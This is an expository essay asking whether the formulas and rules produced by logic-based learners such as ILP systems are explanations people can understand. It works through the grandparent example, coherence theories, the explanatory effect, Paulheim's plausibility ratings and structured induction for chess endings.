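# Whether the formulas found by logic-based learners are meaningful explanations to people

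## What logic-based learners produce and why it is called readable

A logic-based learner is a program that takes examples and returns a formula, a set of rules or a logic program that fits them. Most other machine learning methods produce numbers. A trained neural network, for example, is a large table of weights, and nobody can tell what it has learned by reading the table. A formula consists of named properties and logical connectives, so researchers often call logic-based learners interpretable and offer their output as an explanation of whatever produced the examples. One objection is that a general-purpose learner uses whatever conditions fit the data, so its formulas are incoherent and people cannot make sense of them. An opposing argument is that logic can express almost anything, coherent or not, so we learn nothing from the mere fact that a phenomenon has a formula.

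### Learning what a grandparent is

Much of the work on logic-based learners belongs to inductive logic programming (ILP), the learning of logic programs from examples. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) illustrates the task with an example about a family, and a slightly simplified version contains every part of the task.

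The learner starts with nine facts about who is whose parent. Ann and Steve are the parents of Amy and Andy. Amy and Gavin are the parents of Amelia. Amy is also a parent of Bob, Andy is a parent of Spongebob, and Linda is a parent of Gavin. In logical notation, the fact about Ann and Amy is `parent(ann,amy)`, where `parent` is a predicate, a named property or relation that formulas can use. Together the nine facts form the background knowledge, which the learner has before it receives any examples of the relation it must learn, which is grandparent. Four of the examples are positive: Ann is a grandparent of Amelia, Steve of Amelia, Steve of Spongebob, and Linda of Amelia. One is negative: Amy is not a grandparent of Amelia.

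What the learner has to find is a rule, such as this one:

`grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).`

The capital letters are variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and", which joins the two conditions in a conjunction. So A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C and C is a parent of B. A disjunction ("or") is written as several rules for the same predicate, so `grandparent` holds whenever the conditions of any one rule hold. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever all those in the set are true. Ann is a parent of Amy and Amy is a parent of Amelia, so the rule and the background knowledge together entail `grandparent(ann,amelia)`.

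Here are four candidates that a learner might try, with the number of examples that each entails:

| Conditions for `grandparent(A,B)` | In words | Positives (of 4) | Negatives (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parent(A,B)` | A is a parent of B | 0 | 1 |
| `parent(A,C), parent(D,B)` | A has a child, and B has a parent | 4 | 1 |
| `parent(A,C), parent(C,B)` | A has a child who is a parent of B | 4 | 0 |
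| `parent(A,C), parent(C,D), parent(E,B)` | A has a grandchild, and B has a parent | 4 | 0 |

Two of these fit all five examples. One is the ordinary definition. The other makes anyone with a grandchild a grandparent of anyone with a parent, so Ann would be a grandparent of Gavin, who is not her descendant. A learner that breaks ties by choosing the shorter definition returns the ordinary one, which has two conditions instead of three.

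The general problem has the same shape. Write $B$ for the background knowledge, $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the positive and negative examples, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the hypotheses that the learner may consider. The learner has to return an $H \in \mathcal{H}$ such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-,$$

where $\models$ stands for entailment. In words, the learned program plus the background knowledge entails every positive example and no negative one. Real data contain mislabelled examples, so most systems relax this and look for a program that entails as many positives and as few negatives as possible.

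### How the search goes

The set of all possible programs is infinite, so users restrict it before the search begins. They declare which predicates may appear in a rule and how often, or supply a template such as `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)` for the learner to fill in P, Q and R. With a `parent` predicate, this template provides most of the answer to the grandparent problem, because the learner only has to use `parent` for both Q and R. These restrictions are part of a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one formula over others that fit the examples equally well.

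Within those limits, the search is mechanical. A top-down learner begins with the most general rule, here that everybody is everybody's grandparent, and adds conditions. If a rule misses a positive example, every longer version of that rule misses it too, so the learner can skip them all. Aleph, an old but still popular ILP system, builds its program one rule at a time. It picks a positive example, searches for the best-scoring rule that entails it, removes all the positives that the rule entails, and repeats the process with one of the remaining positives. Its default score is $P - N$, the number of positives entailed minus the number of negatives entailed. The two candidates above that fit perfectly score 4, "A has a child, and B has a parent" scores 3, and "A is a parent of B" scores −1.

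Fit cannot be the whole of it. As Belle points out in *Logic meets Learning*, the examples themselves are a hypothesis that entails the examples: a learner could return its list of four grandparent pairs and satisfy the definition while having learned nothing. Learners therefore limit length or charge for it. Belle gives a common form of the score, for data $D$, as

$$\text{score}(H,D) \propto \log \Pr(D \mid H) - \text{size}(H).$$

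The first term is high when the hypothesis makes the data probable, and the second is a penalty that grows with the size of the hypothesis. Other systems simply count rules or conditions.

The usual reason for penalizing long rules is that they tend to fit accidents of the sample and so predict new cases less accurately; readability is at best a by-product. This argument from accuracy is itself disputed. Cropper and Dumančić report an objection by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that, taken literally, it is false that the shorter of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well will do better on new cases.

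Learners score a formula only on its fit to the examples and its length unless someone adds other criteria. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) remark in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that learners have rarely considered any others. Users can write constraints that no program may violate or give the FastLAS system their own scoring function, and a few researchers have proposed scoring how well a rule's conditions belong together. But by default, the odd definition of a grandparent is rejected only because it is one condition longer. Under Aleph's default score, a single example that wrongly listed Ann as a grandparent of Gavin would be enough to make the odd definition score higher.

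### Rules, trees, programs and temporal formulas

The simplest output is a rule set, an unordered collection of if-then rules. A decision list puts the rules in order, and the reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies.

Decision trees arrange the conditions as a series of questions. The system TILDE builds such trees by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the classes. In an example from Cropper and Dumančić, TILDE is given four machines, the worn parts of each, and what an engineer should do about each machine. The first question in the resulting tree is whether any part is worn. If none is, the machine is fine. If a worn part can't be replaced, the machine goes back to the manufacturer, and otherwise the engineer fixes it. Each path from the top of the tree to an answer amounts to a rule.

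Logic programs can express more, because their rules can refer to one another and to themselves. For example, a learner given a few words and their final letters can return a two-rule program that finds the last element of a list of any length. The first rule says that if the list has only one element, that element is the last. The second says that if the list has more, its last element is the last element of what remains after the first is removed. Prolog, which many ILP systems write their programs in, can express any computation.

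Logic programs can also contain predicates that nobody supplied. Suppose the background knowledge has only `mother` and `father`. A plain definition of grandparent then takes four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father and so on. Some learners, as Cropper and Dumančić show, find something shorter, along these lines:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- new1(X,Y), new1(Y,Z).
new1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
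new1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

Here `new1` is an invented predicate, an intermediate predicate that the learner defines for itself. Anybody who studies its two rules will see that it means "parent", but the reader has to supply that name. Metagol, an ILP system that invents predicates, labels this one `grandparent_1`.

Learners describe behaviour over time with formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reproduce one that an earlier system learned from data. In English, it means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 throughout the period from 473 to 490; otherwise, y is below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Each symbol has an exact meaning, but a reader can work out what the formula is about only with some knowledge of the system that z, y and v_y describe.

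### The claim that such output is readable by nature

The best argument for calling formulas readable starts with their parts, which mean something on their own, unlike a single weight from a neural network. The condition `parent(A,C)` means the same thing in every rule where it occurs, and a person can check it against the facts without knowing how the learner found it. Siu and colleagues think researchers in formal logic mean roughly this when they call a formula interpretable: its numbers and symbols have meanings attached, and it is below some unstated size.

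People can also read the rules in a set separately. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a rule set as a collection of local patterns, each easier to grasp than the whole. The full set is a model of the domain, and the one rule that applies to a given case can serve as the explanation of that case. This works best for unordered rules, because a reader of an ordered list has to keep all the earlier rules in mind. For example, TILDE writes its machine-repair tree as a list whose second rule is "fix the machine if a part is worn", which is bad advice for any machine that the first rule would have sent back to the manufacturer.

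Learned rules are also called readable because people choose their vocabulary. Domain experts often write the background knowledge, so the rules use their terms. When the ILP system Golem learned in the early 1990s to predict which of two drugs is more active, its rules referred to the flexibility and polarisability of chemical groups at particular positions on the molecule, properties that chemists already used. Ryszard Michalski, an early builder of rule learners, designed a description language in the 1970s to make learned concepts readable. According to Sammut's history, *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Michalski wanted few disjunctions, short conjunctions and, if possible, no recursion (no rules that refer to themselves). The argument from vocabulary doesn't cover invented predicates, since no person chose them.

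Finally, a person who can read a rule can repair it. Suppose that every grandparent in the examples happened to be maternal, and the learner returned `grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), mother(C,B)`. A reader can see the mistake and fix it by changing `mother` to `parent`. No single weight in a neural network corresponds to that word. The hope of repairing programs this way is as old as the use of logic in AI. In 1959, John McCarthy proposed that a program should hold what it knows as sentences in a formal language. According to Belle, the main advantage is that outsiders can scrutinise and understand those sentences, and can improve the program's behaviour by making statements to it. McCarthy expected that they could do so with little or no knowledge of how the program works.

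Papers often describe what logic-based learners produce as readable. Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language, and Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, in *Turning 30*, call this crucial for explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey, describes rule-based learners as "clearly transparent" but warns that many rules, or long ones, are harder to interpret. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) calls rule-based models "inherently interpretable" and adds that advice systems work better when experts can edit the patterns directly. More recent papers use similar language. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) presents a software agent's learned policy in "human-interpretable logical form". Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026),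 in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, aim for simple, interpretable hypotheses about why forecasters in north-eastern Italy put particular symbols on their weather maps.

Few of the researchers who call these formulas interpretable have tested whether people can interpret them. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that the field takes the interpretability of rules for granted. Siu and colleagues searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Only three cited any social science in support, and none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret a formula. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. The count relies on a keyword search of titles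 and abstracts, which would miss studies described in unusual words, though Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Some papers mentioned human evaluation but did not carry one out, and one reason given was that the method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment.

Cropper and Dumančić are more careful at the end of their survey than at the beginning, listing explainability as one of the "claimed" advantages of symbolic representations. They cite experiments by Muggleton and colleagues in which learned programs improved people's understanding, and they ask for more work on the conditions under which this happens, especially now that learners invent their own predicates.

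## What it means to understand an explanation

To test whether people understand a learned formula, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding it. A reader might apply a rule correctly to new cases but think it contradicts what they know about the subject. Or they might find nothing wrong with the rule but not regard it as an explanation. Researchers use words like "interpretable" and "meaningful" for formulas that people can apply, find consistent with what they know, or accept as explanations, so two people can agree on the facts about a formula but disagree about whether it is meaningful.

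### Applying a rule, checking it and accepting it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties of models. One model is more comprehensible than another if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to random new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the person's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the person is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right. They call these the syntactic, epistemic and pragmatic aspects of interpretability, respectively.

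Their example of a gap between the first two is the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anyone with a calendar can apply this rule without error, so it is highly comprehensible. But nothing people know about weather connects temperature with whether the date is odd or even, so the rule wouldn't explain the temperature even if it happened to fit a month of measurements.

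Another weather rule is that tomorrow will be about as warm as today. It is easy to apply and agrees with experience, yet few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two rules that a learner found for predicting the quality of life in cities. One rule predicts a high quality of life for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and people rated it highly. The other predicts the same for cities where musicians have made at least one record and at least 22 companies or organisations are based, and people rated it poorly. Both rules are easy to apply and agree with what people know, since it is reasonable to expect some correlation between a city's recording industry and its living standards.

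Each property is measured differently. Experimenters can measure comprehensibility by testing people and counting correct answers. For justifiability, someone first has to write down constraints, such as that a higher value of some measurement should never make a diagnosis less likely, and then count the violations. Plausibility depends on the individual reader, so the only way to measure it is to ask readers.

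Fürnkranz and colleagues treat each property as depending on the one before it. A person has to comprehend a rule before checking it against their knowledge, and won't accept a rule that fails the check. The first claim seems right. The second makes justifiability an awkward standard for scientific discovery, because prior knowledge can be wrong. A learner that found something true and surprising would do worse on justifiability than one that repeated what textbooks already say.

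A reader can apply the definition of an invented predicate without recognising the concept it defines. In the grandparent program, for example, a reader can follow the two rules for `new1` and get every answer right without noticing that `new1` means "parent". For this reason, some experimenters also ask people to name the predicates they have studied. To give the right name, the reader has to connect the definition with something they already know, so Fürnkranz and colleagues count this test as partly epistemic.

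### Michie's criterion and the explanatory effect

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those hypotheses to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the data.

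A neural network that improves with training meets the weak criterion. Systems such as Aleph and Metagol are built to meet the strong one, and a researcher can check that they do by looking at their output. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people. Researchers who call formulas inherently interpretable are in effect assuming that a system that meets the strong criterion will also meet the ultra-strong one.

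Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the ultra-strong criterion as a number. Take one concept, one set of examples and one group of people. Write $A_{\text{examples}}$ for their average accuracy on new cases if they have studied only the examples, and $A_{\text{explained}}$ for their average accuracy if they have briefly studied an explanation based on the theory that the learner found from those examples. The explanatory effect is the difference:

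$$\text{explanatory effect} = A_{\text{explained}} - A_{\text{examples}}.$$

Suppose a test has 20 new cases. People who saw only the examples get 12 right on average, an accuracy of 0.60, and people who saw the explanation get 17 right, or 0.85. The explanatory effect is the difference, 0.25, so the theory is beneficial to this group. Now suppose the theory is so long that its readers lose track and get only 9 right, or 0.45. The effect is then −0.15, and the theory is harmful. Ai and colleagues observed effects in both directions when they taught people simple games.

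The explanatory effect depends on who is in the group, since a program may help logic students but confuse everyone else. It also depends on how hard the concept is to find without help. Most adults shown the family tree and the examples of grandparents would work out the concept themselves and score close to 100%. The learned rule could then barely raise their scores, so its explanatory effect would be near zero even though everyone understood it.

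The name "explanatory effect" also suggests more than the formula measures. If the temperature somewhere really did rise on odd days and fall on even ones, few people would think of looking at the date, so those given the rule would do far better than those who studied only the measurements. The rule would have a large positive explanatory effect, but it wouldn't explain why the temperature followed that pattern.

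### What makes conditions belong together

The objection that general learners produce incoherent formulas concerns more than people's test scores. It is that the conditions in such a formula do not belong together. Conditions can be consistent and still not belong together, as with "the date is odd" and "the air pressure is falling". Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have each tried to say what coherence requires besides consistency.

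In their 1985 article *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that a category is coherent to the extent that it fits a person's background knowledge, especially knowledge of how its properties are connected. They argued that similarity alone cannot explain why some categories seem sensible and others arbitrary, because any two things share endlessly many properties. A plum and a lawnmower, for instance, both weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear well. Before we can count similarities, we have to know which properties matter, and for that we rely on our theories of how the world works. We use such theories when we see a man jump into a swimming pool fully clothed and conclude that he is drunk. Nobody would list jumping into pools clothed as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain it.

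If Murphy and Medin are right, nobody can tell from a learned rule alone whether it is coherent. The conditions "has wings", "has hollow bones" and "weighs little" belong together for a reader who knows something about flight, but might look like a random list to one who doesn't. So a chemist and a layperson can disagree about whether a rule is coherent without either being mistaken.

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory of coherence for scientific hypotheses. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) presents a version in which coherence is a symmetric relation between two propositions. Two propositions cohere if one helps to explain the other or if they jointly explain something else. They can also cohere through analogy, when similar hypotheses explain similar facts. The more propositions an explanation needs, the less each of them coheres with the others,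 so an explanation with ten assumptions is at a disadvantage to one with two.

Propositions "incohere", in Thagard's term, if they contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing. For example, scientists treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction, even though both could have contributed, because neither helps to explain the other. Reports of observations are somewhat acceptable on their own. Beyond that, a proposition's acceptability depends on how well it coheres with the other propositions, and a hypothesis is less acceptable if it leaves most of the relevant evidence unexplained. Thagard's program ECHO represents propositions as a network, with positive links between those that cohere and negative links between those that incohere. Activation spreads from the evidence until each proposition settles at a value between −1 (rejected)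 and 1 (accepted).

For this to work, explanation has to be narrower than deduction. If a proposition implies a fact, that proposition combined with any other also implies it. So if every deduction were an explanation, every hypothesis that explained anything would cohere with every other proposition. Thagard imagines a scientist telling a conference that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets. The audience would laugh, even though the deduction is valid.

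Learned rules can contain baseball scores too. Take the ordinary definition of a grandparent and add the condition that Linda is a parent of Gavin:

`grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B), parent(linda,gavin).`

The new condition is true, so the rule still entails all four positive examples and not the negative one. A learner that penalises length will drop the condition only because it makes the rule longer, not because it is irrelevant to whether Ann is a grandparent.

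Thagard's theory would not detect the irrelevance on its own either. ECHO cannot determine what explains what, so its user enters statements such as "hypotheses H1 and H2 together explain evidence E1". Thagard intends the principle to cover explanations that scientists have actually proposed. The theory can therefore rank explanations once somebody has recognised them as explanations, but nobody has yet done so for a formula that a learner has just produced.

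Ng and Mooney (1990) offer a measure that a computer can calculate from a derivation. Their program ACCEL interprets short texts by abduction, searching for assumptions that, with background knowledge, would entail what the text reports. For the text "John was happy. The exam was easy," ACCEL's background knowledge allows two explanations of John's happiness. He may be an optimist, which takes one assumption, or he may have succeeded in the exam because he took it and studied for it, which takes two. If we always prefer the fewest assumptions, we must conclude that John is an optimist and that the exam has nothing to do with his happiness, but most readers would choose the other explanation.

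Ng and Mooney's criterion is how well an explanation ties the observations together. With $l$ observations and $N$ statements in the whole derivation, coherence is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{1 \le i < j \le l} N_{i,j}}{N \cdot \frac{l(l-1)}{2}},$$

where $N_{i,j}$ is the number of statements that support both observation $i$ and observation $j$. (An observation counts as supporting itself.) The text about John contains four observations: his name, his happiness, the existence of the exam and its easiness. That makes six pairs. The exam explanation adds three statements, that John took the exam, studied and succeeded, for a total of seven. Two pairs are connected, because the existence of the exam and its easiness each help to support John's happiness. So $C = 2/(7 \times 6) = 0.048$. The optimist explanation connects no pairs and scores 0.

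The measure is also less sensitive to how someone writes the background knowledge. Ng and Mooney changed theirs so that nobody needs to study for an easy exam, and so that happiness takes wealth as well as optimism. The exam explanation then needs one assumption and the other needs two, which reverses which explanation is simpler, but the coherence scores barely change, to 0.056 and 0. The length of a learned definition similarly depends on whether someone happened to supply a predicate such as `parent`.

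ACCEL chose the right interpretation for the half dozen texts that Ng and Mooney tried, but that is not much evidence, and its coherence measure was made for stories. Applied to the two grandparent definitions that fit all five examples, the measure favors the worse one. Under the ordinary definition, the derivations of the four positive examples contain 11 statements, and only one of them, that Amy is a parent of Amelia, supports more than one example. The score is $1/(11 \times 6) = 0.015$. Under the odd definition ("A has a grandchild, and B has a parent"), that same fact can appear in the derivations of all four examples, and the score can reach $7/(10 \times 6) = 0.117$. This is nearly eight times as high, because the odd definition can reuse the fact whether or not it has anything to do with the person in question. Judging which connections are relevant seems to require the reader's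 knowledge, as Murphy and Medin thought, and not just a count of connections.

### Valid derivations and answers to questions

These proposals reflect an older disagreement about what an explanation is. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. Inductive logic programming has the same structure. The background knowledge supplies the particular facts, the learned program supplies the general rules, and together they must entail the positive examples. If a valid derivation makes something an explanation, then a learner that succeeds at this task has come close to producing one by construction.

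Deriving the data from a formula comes close to explaining them in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, but they also required the premises to be true and the general premises to be laws. An accidental pattern in a month of temperatures is not a law. A learner can only use a formula's fit and length to tell laws from accidental patterns. Checking the derivation doesn't help, because a derivation from an accidental pattern is just as valid.

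The proof checker Lean tests whether each step of a proof follows, and a proof can pass that test before anyone has an intuitive grasp of why the theorem is true. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Lean accepted the central theorem of an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, had already called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

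The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1977 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so the same fact can have different explanations for people who want to know different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a patient who has caught a disease. A doctor who asks why may want to know about the patient's medical conditions, while the patient may want to know which habit was to blame.

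On van Fraassen's account, a why-question is usually about why one thing is true rather than another. We can use this to distinguish the two grandparent definitions without relying on their length. Suppose someone asks why Ann, rather than Amy, is a grandparent of Amelia. Both definitions provide an answer. Under the ordinary one, Ann has a child who is a parent of Amelia and Amy doesn't. Under the odd one, Ann has a grandchild and Amy doesn't. Now suppose someone asks why Ann is a grandparent of Amelia rather than of Gavin. The ordinary definition still provides an answer, since none of Ann's children is a parent of Gavin, but the odd one doesn't, because it makes Ann a grandparent of Gavin as well.

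So for van Fraassen, asking whether a learned formula is an explanation makes little sense without saying which question it is meant to answer. TILDE's decision tree for machine repairs explains that the engineer should fix a certain machine instead of sending it back because all its worn parts can be replaced. The tree doesn't help someone who wants to know why the parts wore out. The drawback of this view is that no one can certify a formula as an explanation for every reader, because the next reader may have a different question.

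### Which sense each side relies on

People who call logic-based learners interpretable by nature usually mean that the formulas are comprehensible. They expect that readers can follow a formula because its symbols have meanings.

Some critics object that the conditions in a general learner's formulas have no connection that readers would recognise from what they know. This objection relies on coherence and justifiability. The critics conclude that people cannot make sense of such formulas, which follows almost immediately if making sense of a formula means seeing why its conditions belong together. It doesn't follow that people can't apply the formulas correctly, as the rule about odd and even days shows, and only experiments can settle whether they can.

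A derivation can be valid without being an explanation that someone understands. Logic can express almost anything, so formulas exist for both coherent and incoherent phenomena. The existence of a formula therefore doesn't show that anyone could apply it, reconcile it with what they know or accept it as an answer to their question. This argument doesn't assume anything about how people read formulas, and it doesn't imply that any particular formula is unreadable.

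## The case that general learners produce incoherent formulas

A general learner is one that people can use on any subject. It has no information about the subject beyond the examples and the background knowledge they give it. The argument that people cannot make sense of such a learner's formulas has five steps:

1. A general learner chooses among formulas by how well they fit the examples and how short they are.
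2. Among the formulas that fit, those whose conditions do not belong together far outnumber those whose conditions do.
3. So the formula that the learner returns is usually incoherent.
4. People understand a formula by relating its conditions to one another and to what they already know.
5. So people usually cannot make sense of the learner's formula.

### How an incoherent rule wins

Suppose that a learner is looking for a rule to predict which cities have a high quality of life. A rule covers a city if all its conditions hold there. Write $p$ for the number of covered cities that do have a high quality of life and $n$ for the number that don't. The learner scores each rule with the Laplace estimate:

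$$\frac{p+1}{p+n+2}.$$

This is close to the share of covered cities that the rule gets right, but it gives lower scores to rules that cover only a few. A rule that covers one city and gets it right scores 2/3 instead of 1.

One candidate rule has a condition about theatres and another about concert halls. It covers 18 cities with a high quality of life and 2 without, so it scores 19/22, or 0.864. Another candidate has a condition about theatres and one about airlines. It covers 19 cities with a high quality of life and 2 without, so it scores 20/23, or 0.870. The rules are equally long, so the learner chooses the second, which covers one more city with a high quality of life. The score does not measure whether a rule's conditions are related to each other.

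There are also more incoherent rules than coherent ones, so one of them is more likely to cover that extra city. The 679 attributes form 679 × 678 / 2 = 230,181 possible pairs. If the attributes fall into ten equal topics, such as music, transport and climate, only about 22,700 of those pairs, or one in ten, stay within a topic. For rules with three conditions, the share is about one in a hundred. If all pairs were equally good predictors and luck alone decided which scored best on the sample, the best-scoring pair would mix topics nine times out of ten.

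This count covers all pairs, but the argument depends on which pairs fit. Pairs within a topic might fit more often, perhaps because the topic affects quality of life, but they would have to be about nine times as likely to fit as mixed pairs to make up for their smaller number. There is also some reason to expect mixed pairs to fit more often. Cities with many theatres tend to have many concert halls, so a condition about concert halls removes few of the mistakes that a condition about theatres leaves, while a condition about something unrelated may remove more.

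Whether a learner's formulas are coherent also depends heavily on its vocabulary. A chemist who gives a learner thirty properties known to affect a drug's activity excludes most of the incoherent formulas before the search begins.

One reply is that the fault lies in the score, which people can change. The scores of the two rules about theatres differ by only 0.006, so a learner that subtracted 0.01 from the score of any rule that mixes topics would choose the coherent one. Nothing about logic prevents this. As Sammut describes it, Michalski's program INDUCE kept only the best candidates at each stage of its search, and its users defined "best". Quinlan's FOIL, by contrast, chooses each new condition by how much it helps to separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

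So the first step of the argument describes what most learners do by default, but learners can be built to favour coherence. Somebody then has to tell the program which attributes belong together, as the few researchers who have built such learners had to, and the coherent rule may predict less well.

### Rules about cities and countries

Paulheim (2012), in *Generating Possible Interpretations for Statistics from Linked Open Data*, used a rule learner with a very large vocabulary and asked people what they thought of the results. The program, Explain-a-LOD, takes a statistic such as a ranking of cities, looks up each city in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and turns what it finds into attributes. For the 218 cities in a quality-of-living survey by the consultancy Mercer, one of its methods produced 48,441 attributes, including the number of airlines founded in 2000 and headquartered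 in the city. These attributes form about 1.2 billion pairs, before the program discards attributes that are nearly the same for every city.

The program then looked for single attributes that correlate with the statistic, and a standard rule learner looked for combinations. Paulheim gave the best-scoring results to 18 students and researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They rated 75 hypotheses for plausibility from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), 37 of them about quality of living and 38 about corruption in 178 countries. The raters agreed closely with one another. These are some of the average ratings in Explain-a-LOD's *User Study*, a published list of all 75:

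| Condition | Prediction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The city hosts events such as concerts | High quality of living | 3.94 |
| The city has hosted the Summer Olympics | High quality of living | 3.78 |
| At least 33 artists or bands come from the city | High quality of living | 2.72 |
| At least 12 bands come from the city, and it has at most 400,000 inhabitants | High quality of living | 2.67 |
| At least 18 bands come from the city, and at most one airline founded in 2000 has its headquarters there | High quality of living | 1.50 |
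| Musicians have recorded at least two CDs in the city, and nobody produces a compact car there | High quality of living | 1.44 |
| The country has military conflicts, and no radio stations or schools | High corruption | 4.28 |
| The country's international calling code is higher than 221 | High corruption | 1.83 |

The rule about records and companies that Fürnkranz and colleagues contrast with the Olympic rule also comes from this study, where it received a rating of 1.5. Paulheim's paper gives the rule's second condition as "at least 22" companies or organisations, but the published list has "at most 22", which would make the rule much stranger. It is unclear which version the raters saw.

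The best evidence for the argument is that people found the rule about bands and airlines significantly less plausible than the rule that mentions only artists and bands, even though the first is 98.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. Paulheim's explanation is that rule learners may combine arbitrary attributes if that separates the examples well, and that there is "no obvious coherence between bands and airlines". Paulheim expected people to prefer a rule about bands and TV stars, or about airlines and logistics companies, but the study did not include such a rule.

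However, one rule also has an extra condition and a different threshold for bands. Exact thresholds alone seem to put people off. Participants gave 4.0 to the statement that countries with a high Human Development Index have low corruption, but 3.39 to the statement that countries with an index below 0.712 have high corruption. One participant said that longer hypotheses were generally less plausible.

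A rough check of the published list shows that longer hypotheses did worse in one data set but not in the other. Among the hypotheses about cities, the 25 with a single condition average 2.79 and the 12 with two or more average 1.96. For corruption, the averages are 2.60 for single conditions and 2.61 for combinations.

One of the combinations was the rule about conflicts, radio stations and schools, which came second among the 38 hypotheses about corruption. A general learner found it, and it has several conditions, but readers can easily connect them as signs of a state that has broken down. That coherence shouldn't give anyone much confidence in the rule, because "no schools" means only that DBpedia lists none. Paulheim warns that the program treats whatever is missing from the database as absent from the world. People found the rule coherent partly because they took it to be about a real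 lack of schools, which the learner had no data on.

Some of the lowest-rated hypotheses had only one condition, so no conditions could clash. The hypothesis that countries with many mountains have low corruption was rated 1.39 because people saw no link between the condition and the prediction. The rule about calling codes is similar. Codes above 221 mostly belong to African countries, and when the hypothesis said "African countries" instead, its rating was 4.06. Two descriptions of nearly the same countries can therefore differ greatly in plausibility, but a learner that counts only right and wrong predictions scores them almost the same.

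All these ratings are about plausibility. Anyone with the relevant figures could apply the rule about bands and airlines without a mistake.

### Correct chess programs that a master could not follow

Researchers had met the problem in chess long before Explain-a-LOD. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes how Ross Quinlan used ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples, on endings with king and rook against king and knight. In one version, the tree had to determine whether the side with the rook had a move that would let it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the reply. With 49 attributes and 715 examples, ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree with 84 tests. The tree ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write.

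Quinlan's tree was accurate, but it was "completely opaque" to the chess master who saw it. According to Michie, Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett confirmed the effect with other chess endings in 1982, and colleagues in industry had the same trouble with trees for finding faults in circuit boards.

Even when a program is always right, it can matter whether people understand it. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) gives an example. In 1975, productivity at a Hoogovens steel mill fell after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. They stood back until things were clearly going wrong, and then intervened too late.

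Shapiro and Niblett developed structured induction as a remedy. A chess expert breaks the main question into smaller ones, and breaks those down again until a programmer can code each one directly. ID3 then learns a small tree for each small question, starting at the bottom, while the expert supplies examples and corrects mistakes. Each finished tree gets a meaningful name and becomes a single attribute in the tree above it. In the harder of Shapiro's two endings, no tree could use more than seven attributes.

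In that ending, White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. The top-level tree applies five tests, and a chess player can see why each one is there. If White can safely capture the rook, White wins. Otherwise, White fails to win if Black has a simple way to delay the promotion, if Black controls the promotion square, if White is in stalemate, or if Black threatens a delayed skewer, in which the rook checks the king and then takes the new queen behind it. In every other position, White wins.

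Shapiro also gave ID3 all the lowest-level attributes at once, without the expert's breakdown. Different starting settings produced 50 trees that classified every position correctly. For the simpler ending, king and pawn against king, the same method produced 128 correct trees. This supports the claim that many formulas fit equally well. The trouble was not size, because the 50 unstructured trees averaged 95.6 nodes (questions and answers), fewer than the 108 in Shapiro's structured solution, which was supposed to be the readable one.

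With structured induction, people can get a readable result from a general learner, but they supply most of the organisation themselves. The nine trees in the structured solution needed only 61 examples in total. When ID3 learned from the same examples without the expert's breakdown of the problem, its trees correctly classified 72.1% of positions on average. Shapiro estimated that the breakdown accounted for 84% of the structured solution's power to classify positions.

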